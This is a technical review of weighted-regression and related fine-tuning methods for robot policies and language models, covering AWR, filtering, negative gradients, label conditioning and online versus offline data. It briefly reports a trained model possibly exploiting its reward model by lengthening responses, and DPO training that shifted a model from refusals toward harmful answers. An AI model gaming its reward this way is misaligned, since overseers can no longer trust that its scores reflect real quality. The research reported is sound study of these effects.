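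When outcomes are uncertain, seeing an action once is also not enough to judge it. In one of Liu's examples, the reference policy chooses a main action half the time, and this action succeeds 75% of the time. The other half of its choices are spread over many rare actions, which each appear about once in the log and have a 50% chance of success. Rare actions that happened to succeed therefore have a recorded success rate of 100%. A method that uses these recorded averages directly gives such actions at least half its probability at low temperatures. Liu's alternative avoids this mistake by lowering its estimate for any action with few samples.

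RWR at a very low temperature does not fail as badly, because it imitates all the recorded successes, and most of those come from the main action. It chooses the main action 60% of the time and succeeds 65% of the time, compared with 62.5% in the log. Always choosing the main action would succeed 75% of the time. To get closer to that, developers could give less weight to successes from actions that appear only once or twice in the log, for instance by combining the results of similar actions before calculating the weights.

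## Bad examples: imitated weakly, discarded or labelled

Weighted regression imitates bad examples less strongly than good ones, but never trains a policy to avoid them. If the network can memorise its data, this difference in strength may disappear. Developers can instead discard the bad examples, train directly against them, or keep them but label them as bad. In a 2025 robot study, labels worked much better than weights on the same data. A 2026 study found that soft weights can still work well, at least when the part of the policy being trained is small.

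### Why a small weight still pushes upward

Each example adds $w_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ to the training objective. Because $w_i$ is always positive, each example on its own raises the probability of its action, however bad the action was. Park and colleagues point out that other actions recorded in the same situation can keep a bad action's probability down, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1.

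Suppose each action in a situation has its own adjustable score $z_a$, and the policy turns these scores into probabilities. The gradient of the objective is then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_a} \sum_i w_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s) = W_a - W\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $W_a$ is the total weight of the examples of action $a$ and $W$ is the total for all examples in that situation. Training lowers an action's score only while its probability exceeds its share of the weight, $W_a/W$.

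If the log has only one action for a situation, that share is 1 whatever the weight. Weights of 0.01 and 100 both lead to a policy that always repeats the recorded action, and the weight only affects how fast training gets there. Exact camera images and joint angles rarely recur, so almost every situation in a robot log has just one action. A network flexible enough to fit each situation separately can memorise the whole log, which turns AWR into plain imitation. Kozakowski and colleagues gave much the same explanation for AWR's poor results with little data.

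Park and colleagues present this as a theoretical problem, and their experiments do not separate its effect from those of AWR's other weaknesses. Training usually stops before the network has memorised everything, and an example with a weight of 20 has 400 times the influence of one with a weight of 0.05. The network also uses the same parameters for similar situations, so a good action in one can compete with a bad action in another. The problem should therefore be worst for large networks trained for a long time on small datasets.

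### One response per prompt, or two

Language models are large enough to memorise a fine-tuning set, and many logs have only one response to each prompt. A model trained on such a log by weighted regression would, after enough passes, learn the bad responses as thoroughly as the good ones.

The problem is smaller if the starting model wrote the responses itself. Imitating its own responses with equal weights does not change the model on average, because $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)] = 0$. Subtracting a constant $c$ from every weight therefore leaves the average update unchanged:

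$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[w\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(w - c)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

If two equally likely responses have weights of 1.65 and 0.61, subtracting the average weight gives 0.52 and −0.52 and leaves the average update unchanged. Below-average responses therefore lose probability even though their original weights are positive. The two updates are exactly equal only at the start of training, before the model has moved away from the one that wrote the responses. If a weaker model wrote them, the updates differ from the start.

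Preference data have two responses to each prompt, which compete for probability to some extent. With scores of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, the preferred response gets 73% of the weight and the rejected one 27%. But a response of 100 tokens usually starts with a probability far below 27%, so training makes both responses more likely.

The two responses compete at the token where they diverge. Suppose both begin "You should", then the good one continues with "see a doctor" and the bad one with "double the dose". If the model initially gave "double" a probability of 40%, training lowers it toward 27%. After that token, each response has only one recorded continuation, and the model learns the rest of the bad answer as fully as the rest of the good one. So training makes the model less likely to start the bad answer but more likely to complete it once started.

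The table shows what each treatment tends to do to a bad response.

| Treatment | Log has only the bad response | Log has a good and a bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Soft weights | The bad response becomes more likely | Both become more likely, the good one more so |
| Filtering | No direct effect | The good response becomes more likely |
| Negative gradients | The bad response becomes less likely, and other responses gain | The good response gains relative to the bad one, but may become less likely overall |
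| Conditioning | The bad response becomes more likely under the "bad" label | Each response becomes more likely under its own label |

### A robot test with shuffled weights

In *AWLS*, Tang, He and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether soft weights make a difference. They used DexArt, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot hand operates objects with moving parts, such as a laptop or a faucet. They started with a policy that had learned by plain imitation to turn a camera observation and random noise into a short sequence of movements. They froze this policy and trained a much smaller network, with about 1 million parameters, to adjust the noise.

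The small network learned to reproduce the demonstrated actions, weighted by their advantage. Tang and colleagues rescaled the advantages to between 0 and 1 within each batch, so the weights ranged from 1 to 20. The demonstrations came from expert policies that nearly always succeeded but were sometimes slow or hesitant. The table shows average success rates over four tasks.

| Training | Success rate (%) |
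|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 55.2 |
| Noise adjustment, equal weights | 55.9 |
| Noise adjustment, weights shuffled among the actions | 55.3 |
| Noise adjustment, better half of the demonstrations | 60.2 |
| Noise adjustment, soft weights | 62.2 |

The shuffled weights had the same values as the real ones but were unrelated to the quality of the actions, and they brought no gain. The improvement with the real weights therefore came from the information in the advantages. If soft weighting had turned into plain imitation, it would also have scored about 55.

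Network size may explain why it did not. When Tang and colleagues also trained the far larger part of the policy that produces the movements, success fell to 58.2%. When they trained the part that processes the observations as well, it fell to 52.5%, below plain imitation. This fits the memorisation argument, but changing a pretrained network can also do other damage, and the study did not separate these effects.

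The advantage over filtering is less certain. Each success rate comes from 240 attempts, so its standard error is about 3 points. The filter also kept or removed whole demonstrations, while the soft weights distinguished between individual actions, so part of the difference may come from this finer weighting and not from keeping the poorer demonstrations.

In a harder test, Tang and colleagues mixed in demonstrations with enough added noise to cut the expert's success rate from nearly 100% to below 20%. With equal numbers of clean and noisy demonstrations, clean actions had on average about 2.3 times the weight of noisy ones, so the noisy ones still had about 30% of the total. The method still did better than plain imitation. On real robots, it succeeded in 65 of 100 attempts, compared with 45 for the frozen policy.

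With soft weights, a robot can also learn from failed attempts. In *OGPO*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each attempt into stages wherever the gripper opened or closed, and used a vision-language model to judge which stages of a failed attempt had reached their goal. A good grasp could then receive a high weight even if the robot later dropped the object. Combining this weighted loss with plain imitation of successful demonstrations worked better in simulated tests than imitation alone.

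These results weaken the case for abandoning soft weights, but neither study compared soft weights with labels. For language models, the results suggest training a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest frozen, which developers often already do to save memory. Tests are still needed to show whether this also makes reward weights more effective.

### Training against bad responses

Policy-gradient methods multiply $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ by the advantage, so a response with a negative advantage loses probability. DPO also lowers the probability of the rejected response relative to the preferred one. Such negative gradients suit language models better than the simple robot policies of earlier studies. Training a normally distributed robot policy against a bad command can push the average command further and further from it, without showing which command would be better. When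 training makes a bad response less likely in a language model, the lost probability goes to other responses, many of which are already sensible because of pretraining.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO can make the preferred response less likely along with the rejected one, because its loss depends only on their relative probabilities. This tends to happen when the model represents the two responses in similar ways. The upward push on one then largely cancels the downward push on the other, and what remains can favour a third response. In a simple example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

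The effect can be dangerous. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations greatly reduced the problem. Weighted regression is much less prone to it because it raises the preferred response's probability through a term that does not depend on lowering the probability of another response.

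Bad examples can also teach a model things that good ones cannot. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning by Eight-Fold*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on its own correct solutions to maths problems was as useful as doubling the number of problems. But a solution with a correct answer can contain a faulty or irrelevant step, and imitating the solution reinforces that step too.

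Incorrect solutions helped remove such habits, as long as the training accounted for which steps had gone wrong. Setlur and colleagues estimated the advantage of each step from sampled continuations. Training against the bad steps gave the same gain as using eight times as much data. They prove that this method is equivalent to a form of advantage-weighted reinforcement learning whose weights, unlike those of AWR, can be negative.

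Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) went further in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They had models generate new solutions, then trained them only on the incorrect ones, to make those less probable. This often matched or beat PPO and GRPO, whether the model had one attempt at a problem or as many as 256. Training only on correct solutions improved the first attempt but made the model less likely to solve a problem when given many attempts, because its solutions became less varied.

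These models generated new responses during training, which limits the risk of negative gradients. Once a bad response becomes unlikely, the model stops producing it, so training stops lowering its probability. In a fixed dataset, the same response appears in every pass, and its log probability can fall without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by multiplying each negative update by $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$, capped at 1. The updates then shrink as the response becomes rarer, but computing the ratio requires the behaviour policy's probabilities, $\mu(y \mid x)$.

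### RECAP: a label instead of a weight

Advantage conditioning trains on every example and labels each one as good or bad. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, applied it at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Their policy was a large pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Their method, RECAP, alternates between collecting attempts with the robot and retraining on all the data so far.

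People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Each time step has a reward of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large extra penalty. In a successful attempt, the return at any step is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict the return from the camera images and the instruction. It gives a probability for each of 201 ranges of returns, and the average of this distribution is the value.

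To judge an action, RECAP compares the value before it with the value 50 steps, or one second, later:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{49} r_{t+k} + V(s_{t+50}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs another 1,000 steps to fold a shirt, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. Ignoring the rescaling of values between tasks, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the prediction rises to 1,200, the advantage is −250.

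During training, RECAP places the text "Advantage: positive" before an action if its advantage exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Usually, about 40% of the robot's own recent actions exceed the threshold. When a person takes over to correct a mistake, RECAP labels all the person's actions as positive. After training, the model always receives the positive label.

In theory, this leads to the same policy as filtering. By Bayes' rule,

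$$\pi(a \mid s, +) = \mu(a \mid s)\, \frac{p(+ \mid s, a)}{p(+ \mid s)}$$

where $+$ stands for the positive label. In the earlier example with three actions, a threshold of zero excludes A and gives B a probability of 75% and C 25%, just as imitating only B and C would. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.25. The label does not distinguish C from B, although C is better.

Conditioning also trains the model on the examples that filtering would discard. A slow or clumsy attempt still contains information about how cloth moves and how the gripper closes. The negative label lets the model learn from such an attempt without imitating it when asked for good behaviour.

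### Folding laundry with the same data

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with AWR and PPO on a task in which a robot had 200 seconds to take a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, fold it and stack it. All three methods used the same robot data, most of which RECAP had helped to collect. AWR reached a reasonable success rate, but its policies were much slower and folded fewer items per hour. AWR and PPO struggled to improve on the starting policy, which had already been fine-tuned on demonstrations. After two rounds of 300 attempts, RECAP folded about 50% more items per hour than its starting policy, and by far the most of the three methods.

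From the argument about positive weights, we would expect AWR to be slow here, because the demonstrations were mostly successful but slow, and AWR imitates slow successes too. For this task, Amin and colleagues raised the threshold so that only about 10% of the data had a positive label. If advantages are normally distributed, the average advantage in the top 10% is about 1.75 standard deviations above the overall average. To match this, AWR would need a temperature of 0.57 standard deviations, which would reduce its effective sample size to about 5% of the data. Conditioning on the label can be just as selective while still training on all the data.

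However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the label, because RECAP started from a model that had already seen advantage labels during pretraining, while AWR started from one that had not. AWR could also have been slow because its temperature was too high, and a single task is not enough to rule this out.

Hu and colleagues had found the same ranking in a language model two years earlier. Conditioning beat both filtering and RWR, although their RWR weighted the examples almost equally. Neither study compared conditioning with weighted regression at a range of temperatures.

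### When labels are wrong or ignored

Conditioning depends on accurate labels. RECAP assumes that human corrections are always good, which may be reasonable for a robot arm but less so for a humanoid with complicated hands. *ROVE* (2026) found that even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hands back when they take over a humanoid. Imitating all their corrections made the policy worse than training on demonstrations alone. ROVE penalises this initial period of adjustment when it estimates values. On average, it did better than RECAP and filtered imitation on two tasks. For language models, the equivalent mistake would be to label every human-written response as good.

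The label can also fail to affect what the policy does. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, trained robots on 100 clean demonstrations and 100 with deliberate mistakes and retries. They compared RECAP-style labels with labels from a classifier that predicts directly whether the robot has made progress between two moments. They also tried feeding the label into every layer of the network that produces the movements, instead of putting it in the prompt. The table shows success rates in percent, from 30 attempts each.

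| Training | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, clean demonstrations | 46.7 | 6.7 |
| Imitation, all demonstrations | 50.0 | 3.3 |
| RECAP-style labels in the prompt | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| Classifier labels in the prompt | 70.0 | 40.0 |
| Classifier labels in every layer | 90.0 | 56.7 |

The extra demonstrations made little difference with plain imitation. Better labels helped on both tasks, and so did feeding the label into the network more directly. On bowl stacking, the RECAP-style labels wrongly marked 29% of the useful moments as bad. Each result comes from 30 attempts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues did not test AWR or filtering with the same labels.

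A language model may follow a label in its prompt more readily, since prompts already control much of what it does. When Hu and colleagues put a score of 5 in the prompt, their model answered a question about time management with detailed advice, but with a score of −5 it wrote an unrelated programming exercise. Asking for a 5 worked in this test, though most training examples scored between −2.5 and 2.5, and such data give a model little evidence of what so high a score should mean. Amin and colleagues saw a related problem in a robot, whose movements could become overly aggressive when they strengthened the effect of the positive label too much.

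Labels do not prevent memorisation either. If every prompt has only one response, a large enough model can learn each response from the prompt alone and ignore the label. Raw scores add to this problem because they partly reflect the prompt rather than the response, which labels based on the advantage avoid. Including several responses of different quality to the same prompt would force the model to use the labels, because nothing else in the input would distinguish a good response from a bad one.

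## Improving beyond the data

A policy can go beyond its log in four ways. It can do better than the log's average, or better than the best recorded action in a given situation. It can also join parts of different recordings into a sequence that nobody recorded, or take an action that appears nowhere in the log.

Weighted regression reliably improves on the average behaviour in the dataset, provided the scores are sound. The policy it would learn with a perfect fit cannot outperform the best recorded behaviour, because a weighted average of the recorded rewards can't exceed the largest of them. The method can combine parts of different recorded examples, but it often fails to identify when doing so would increase the reward. Its training target never includes unrecorded behaviour, although a network may produce some by generalising.

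Two arguments explain these limits in robotics, but both are weaker for language models that write single responses. A third problem, that a fixed log contains too few examples of very good behaviour, applies to them almost unchanged.

### The range of recorded actions

The first argument is geometric. If a robot policy uses a normal distribution, weighted regression sets its average command in a given situation to

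$$\bar a = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Reward-weighted regression averages the recorded commands using non-negative weights, so the result lies in their convex hull. If the arm has tried torques of 1, 2 and 6 and the best torque is 8, no temperature brings the average above 6. A policy gradient can go higher if the value function predicts that slightly more torque would be better.

Averaging can produce a command inside the hull that is better than any in the log. If the arm tried torques of 1 and 3, with equal rewards, and the best torque is 2, weighted regression outputs 2. This is luck, since the same averaging can steer an arm into a post that stands between two good movements. The hull is a strict limit only when the policy fits each situation separately. A network that has learned a trend across situations may extend it beyond the recorded commands.

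### One step of improvement

The second argument is that an advantage compares actions on the assumption that the behaviour policy chooses all later actions. It can therefore undervalue an action whose benefit depends on acting better later.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup. Fetching a chipped cup from the counter scores 0.5, and fetching a good cup from a closed drawer scores 1. An old controller made 80 attempts. In 40 it took the chipped cup, and in the other 40 it opened the drawer but dropped the good cup, scoring 0. A human operator made ten attempts with the drawer already open and grasped the good cup every time. The best plan is to open the drawer and then grasp like the human, but no recorded attempt does both.

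At $\beta = 0.2$, the policy learned by weighted regression uses the grasp 97% of the time when the drawer is open. When the drawer is closed, the policy opens it only 8% of the time, because every recorded attempt that began with the drawer closed failed. Using learned action values for the behaviour policy raises this to 18%, because an open drawer led to success in 10 of 50 cases, so opening it is worth 0.2. Under the new policy, opening the drawer would be worth 0.97, and a second step of improvement with this value would raise the probability of opening it to 91%.

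Researchers call this joining of recordings stitching. Weighted regression does stitch in the example, since the robot grasps well whenever it happens to open the drawer. But it lacks a value estimate that would lead the robot to open the drawer. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) can supply one. If underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, IQL assigns the open drawer a value of 0.69, and a robot trained by weighted regression with that value opens the drawer 72% of the time. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that IQL bases its value updates on the Bellman optimality equations, which value each situation by the best action available there.

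Taking only one step is often wise, all the same. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimated the behaviour policy's action values, improved the policy once and stopped. They compared the results with the best published scores of methods that keep re-estimating values as the policy changes. Some of their results on simulated walking and running robots were:

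| Data | Plain imitation | One step, exponential weights | One step, KL penalty | Best repeated method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-quality policy | 42.1 | 48.6 | 55.6 | 46.3 |
| Hopper, replay of earlier training | 21.2 | 94.1 | 71.0 | 48.6 |
| Walker, medium and expert policies | 93.6 | 112.9 | 110.9 | 111.0 |
| HalfCheetah, random actions | 2.2 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 35.4 |

A single step of policy improvement usually did at least as well as repeated steps, except on random data. Results were similar when both were compared within one implementation. On medium-quality Hopper data, one step with a KL penalty scored 83.3 and repeated steps scored about 54. On random HalfCheetah data, one step scored 6.9 and repeated steps scored up to 16.3.

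Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the failures of repeated policy improvement to distribution shift, which grows with every step, and to errors in the value estimates. Each step favors actions whose values are overestimated, and the next round of estimation spreads those errors. The researchers expect repetition to help when the dataset is large and covers many actions, which fits the results on random data.

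The case for value learning is strongest on long tasks. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) found that offline reinforcement learning can significantly outperform imitation when rewards are sparse or the data are noisy. With noisy enough data, offline reinforcement learning from poor behaviour could even beat imitation of an expert, especially on long tasks.

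A method that needs less computation keeps the value estimates fixed and takes several small steps, holding each new policy near the previous one instead of near the data. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) prove that two such steps can reach policies that no single step can, when closeness is measured by the ordinary distance between actions. With a behaviour-constrained policy gradient, four steps averaged 79.9 over a middle range of step sizes, compared with 41.9 for one. At small step sizes the averages were close, 69.1 and 66.6, so the main benefit was that a wider range of step sizes worked.

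When the first step was AWR, extra steps helped on one Hopper dataset, but on two expert datasets they ruined a policy that had been good after the first step. In theory, repeating exact AWR steps with fixed advantages should gain nothing, because multiplying by $\exp(A/\beta)$ twice is the same as multiplying once by $\exp(2A/\beta)$. Any benefit must come from the limits of the network or the normal distribution.

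### Why the original method could go further

Peters and Schaal's robot arms tried new commands in every round, so exploration noise could produce some outside the earlier range, and the next round could favour the better of these.

Suppose the reward equals the command, commands start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the temperature $\beta$ is 1. Each round of weighted regression raises the mean by 1 and leaves the spread unchanged, so after ten rounds of fresh data the mean is about 10. The largest of 1,000 commands from the first round is typically about 3.2. An offline learner trained only on those commands can't average more than the largest of them at any temperature.

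Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that repeated rounds can lead all the way to the best policy. They consider weights equal to the return itself, for which the exact update is

$$\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^{\pi_n}(s,a)}{V^{\pi_n}(s)}\, \pi_n(a \mid s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi_n}$ and $V^{\pi_n}$ are the values under the latest policy, not the policy that produced the first batch. The value of each situation never falls, and it rises wherever the policy's actions differ in value.

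In the earlier example, a policy chose A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Adding 1 to each reward makes them all positive, giving 1, 2 and 3. One update then changes the probabilities to 40%, 40% and 20%. After ten updates, the policy chooses C about 95% of the time.

The theorem assumes that:

- every reward is positive
- the first policy gives every action a positive probability
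- each update uses exact values for the current policy
- the policy can represent any probabilities, with no approximation by a network

When the sets of situations and actions are finite, the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as a geometric sequence. With continuous actions, convergence can be slower. Štrupl and colleagues illustrate the result in a small grid of four rooms, where policies from 100 random starts converged smoothly to the best policy.

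A fixed log breaks the third condition and usually the second. The theorem also does not cover exponential weights, because transforming the rewards can change which policy is best. For example, two steps that each earn 2 are better than one that earns 3 followed by one that earns 0. Exponentiating the rewards at $\beta = 1$ before adding them gives totals of 14.8 and 21.1, so the worse sequence appears better.

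This reversal can't happen when a language model receives one reliable score for a whole response, because the exponential keeps the scores in order. Repeated exact updates then give

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \underbrace{e^{r/\beta} \cdots e^{r/\beta}}_{k \text{ times}} \;=\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/k}\right)$$

Thus $k$ rounds at temperature $\beta$ have the same target as one round at $\beta/k$. The second robot argument does not apply here because a response's score does not depend on what the policy would do afterwards, so there is nothing to re-evaluate after the first step. The argument can still apply to agents that act over many turns and to methods that estimate an advantage for each token.

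With unlimited data, fresh responses achieve nothing that a lower temperature could not, but they help a great deal when the log is finite. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and the temperature $\beta$ equals their standard deviation, $\sigma$. One round raises the average score by $\sigma$, with an effective sample size of 37% of the batch. Three rounds with fresh data raise it by $3\sigma$, and the effective sample size is still 37% in each round. Reaching the same average in one offline step requires $\beta = \sigma/3$, which cuts the effective sample size to $e^{-9}$, or 0.012%, of the log.

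Three fresh batches of about 33,000 responses, 100,000 in total, would each provide about 12,000 effective examples. If all 100,000 came from the starting policy, the formula gives 12 effective examples. In practice the offline learner would miss the target, because the best of 100,000 responses is typically only about $4.4\sigma$ above the mean and the target should produce many better ones.

The calculation somewhat overstates the gain from repetition, because it assumes that responses stay equally varied. A real model's responses often become more alike as it trains, which reduces the gain from later rounds. Repetition also has no natural stopping point. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, point out that if each update is held near only the previous policy, the model eventually puts all its probability on the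 highest-scoring response. To keep the usual RLHF target, they either hold every round near the original model or subtract the reward already built into the current policy.

### Do fresh responses help language models?

The clearest test varied only how often the training responses were refreshed. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on its own solutions to maths problems. In the offline run, the starting model generated all the solutions. In the other runs, the model used to generate them was updated to the latest version every 100, 10 or 1 training updates. The table shows accuracy in percent.

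| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, refreshed every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline training gained 6.3 points on Math500, and refreshing every 100 updates gained 11.5. Refreshing more often did not clearly help further. This fits the calculation above, in which a few large rounds avoid most of the loss of effective examples.

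The gap was wider on everyday requests. With GPT-4 as judge, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with offline DPO and to 83.1% with fully online DPO. Online training also made responses longer, so part of the difference may come from the trained model exploiting the reward model. Because refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable for these requests, the researchers used intervals of 5 and 10.

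These runs used DPO, and no comparable experiment varies the refresh rate for exponentially weighted regression. The nearest evidence comes from *Aletheia*, where models trained on filtered responses did better when the responses were fresh.

Kim and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the benefit. Each update brings the policy closer to the target, so its next responses cover the target better and teach it more. They prove this for preference comparisons and a policy whose scores are linear in a set of features. Let $C$ measure how poorly the first policy covers the target, $\varepsilon$ the acceptable error in the parameters and $R$ a limit on their size. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the number of comparisons needed is

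$$n_{\text{offline}} \sim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \sim \max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these are 1 million and about 39,000. Fresh data do not remove the initial difficulty, because the size of the first batch must still be roughly $C$. The offline figure is for the hardest cases, and much less data can be enough if the log is well chosen. Another of their methods draws half of each batch from a distribution designed in advance to cover all the features, and then needs only two rounds.

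The same analysis suggests an advantage of scored logs. Human comparisons are noisy, while a reward model gives exact score differences. Kim and colleagues note that, in the linear setting, fitting those differences recovers the target exactly given enough responses, without further rounds. Weighted regression does not get this benefit, because it fits a probability distribution to a weighted sample and so remains sensitive to which responses are in the log.

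Iterative methods also do better for reasons other than fresh responses. Tajwar and colleagues found an advantage for on-policy data. Tang and colleagues found the same in a separate 2024 study, and examined the data, loss, optimisation and model size as possible causes. Zhang and colleagues argue in their 2026 study of preference distillation that both groups overlooked the quality of the reward model.

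In their controlled test, models with 2.8 billion parameters had an average win rate of 63.3% with offline DPO and 72.7% after three rounds of iterative DPO. Offline training with a separate reward model's probabilities as labels reached 68.0%, about half the gain. The other half may come from fresh responses. RWR already has a separate reward model, so it may gain less than DPO from going online.

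Iteration can also magnify a reward model's mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 45% of the preference labels, offline DPO's average win rate was still 37.6%, but iterative DPO's fell from 19.3% after one round to 11.3% after three.

### What a language model can add to its log

Language models have some ways around the limits that robots face. For tokens, the convex hull of the recorded choices is the set of all probability distributions over them, so the model doesn't have to output an average. It can also combine recorded pieces in new ways as it writes.

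Suppose a good opening and a good ending each add 1 point to a response's score. Half the responses in the dataset have a good opening and a poor ending, and the other half have a poor opening and a good ending. All score 1, so their weights are equal. A model that learns openings and endings separately will combine two good parts a quarter of the time, scoring 2. It will combine two poor parts equally often, so recombination alone leaves the average at 1. But if the model writes eight responses and a reward model picks the best, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the eight scores 2.

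A model can also outperform everyone who produced its training data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than all the players in the data. They attribute this to sampling at a low temperature. Suppose every player plays the best move 60% of the time and each of ten worse moves 4% of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly also plays the best move 60% of the time, but sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities before rescaling them, raises this to 96%.

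This works because the players make different mistakes. If most of them made the same mistake in some position, a low sampling temperature would make the model repeat it nearly every time. Weighted regression can help in that case because it takes into account a move's reward as well as how often players chose it, so it can favour a rare good move over a common bad one.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the averaging out of errors "skill denoising". They distinguish it from "skill selection", in which a model draws on different experts for different problems, and "skill generalisation", in which a model goes beyond what any one expert knows. In an artificial setting with simulated experts, they found that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model surpass its sources.

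Pretraining extends this further by letting a model answer well in ways that no logged response illustrates. The exact target of weighted regression excludes such answers, so the model can still produce them only because fine-tuning is brief and the model generalises. Weighted regression can make such abilities more likely to appear, but it weights only logged responses and doesn't test new ones. Improvement from new responses requires either fresh attempts, like those RECAP collects on its robots, or a way to recognise a good new answer when the model writes one.

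### Getting more from the same responses

Several methods are meant to provide some of the benefits of reinforcement learning without generating new responses. They change the weights on the training examples during training according to the model's own probabilities.

Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), which Qin and Springenberg proposed in 2025, starts from a bound much like the one behind the original RWR. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, set out the argument for responses that come from a policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and have a reward $R$ of 0 or 1. For any distribution $q$, the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$ gives

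$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{q}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \cdot \frac{\pi}{q}\, R\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{q}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi}{q}\right) R\right]$$

Choosing $q = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ turns the right-hand side into SFT on the successful responses, but this bound loosens as the policy moves away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A $q$ closer to the current policy gives a tighter bound, so iw-SFT weights each successful response by $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. A response that has become 1.5 times as likely since training began counts 1.5 times as much. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the limits on this weight as 0.2 and 1.8.

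A tighter bound need not lead to a better policy. If each update fitted its weighted data exactly, the first would give all the probability to the successful responses, in proportion to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and later updates would change nothing. Ordinary filtering has the same target, so the extra weights can help only by changing the policy reached when training stops short of an exact fit. In the experiments of *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, iw-SFT behaved much like the paper's own method during training but ended with lower performance.

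Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) makes a larger difference. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, observe that the SFT gradient is equivalent to a policy gradient in which each response has a weight of $1/\pi(y \mid x)$, so responses the model finds unlikely can dominate. They cancel this factor by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big[\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big] \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

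where $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the weight as a constant. A token with a probability of 0.9 has 90 times the weight of one with a probability of 0.01.

On five maths benchmarks, a Qwen2.5-Math model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. The same model then learned from about 140,000 of its own correct solutions. Its average reached 24.0% with ordinary filtering, 23.2% with DPO and 32.0% with GRPO, which generated fresh solutions. DFT reached 35.4% with the same fixed data as filtering.

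On this evidence, an offline method can beat an on-policy one. It does not follow that the model learned to solve problems that were beyond it before. Hu, Zhou and colleagues show that if every DFT update were exact, then after $k$ updates the probability of each next token $v$ would be

$$p_k(v) \;\propto\; p_0(v)\, p_{\mathrm{data}}(v)^k$$

If two tokens start equally likely and the data contain them 60% and 40% of the time, the more common one reaches a probability of 98% after ten updates. In the limit, the model always produces the most common token in the data. DFT therefore builds something like a low sampling temperature into the model. As with the chess players, this helps when the most common continuation is right and mistakes are scattered. Wu and colleagues tested their models at a sampling temperature of 1, which favors a model with more concentrated probabilities even if it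 has learned nothing new.

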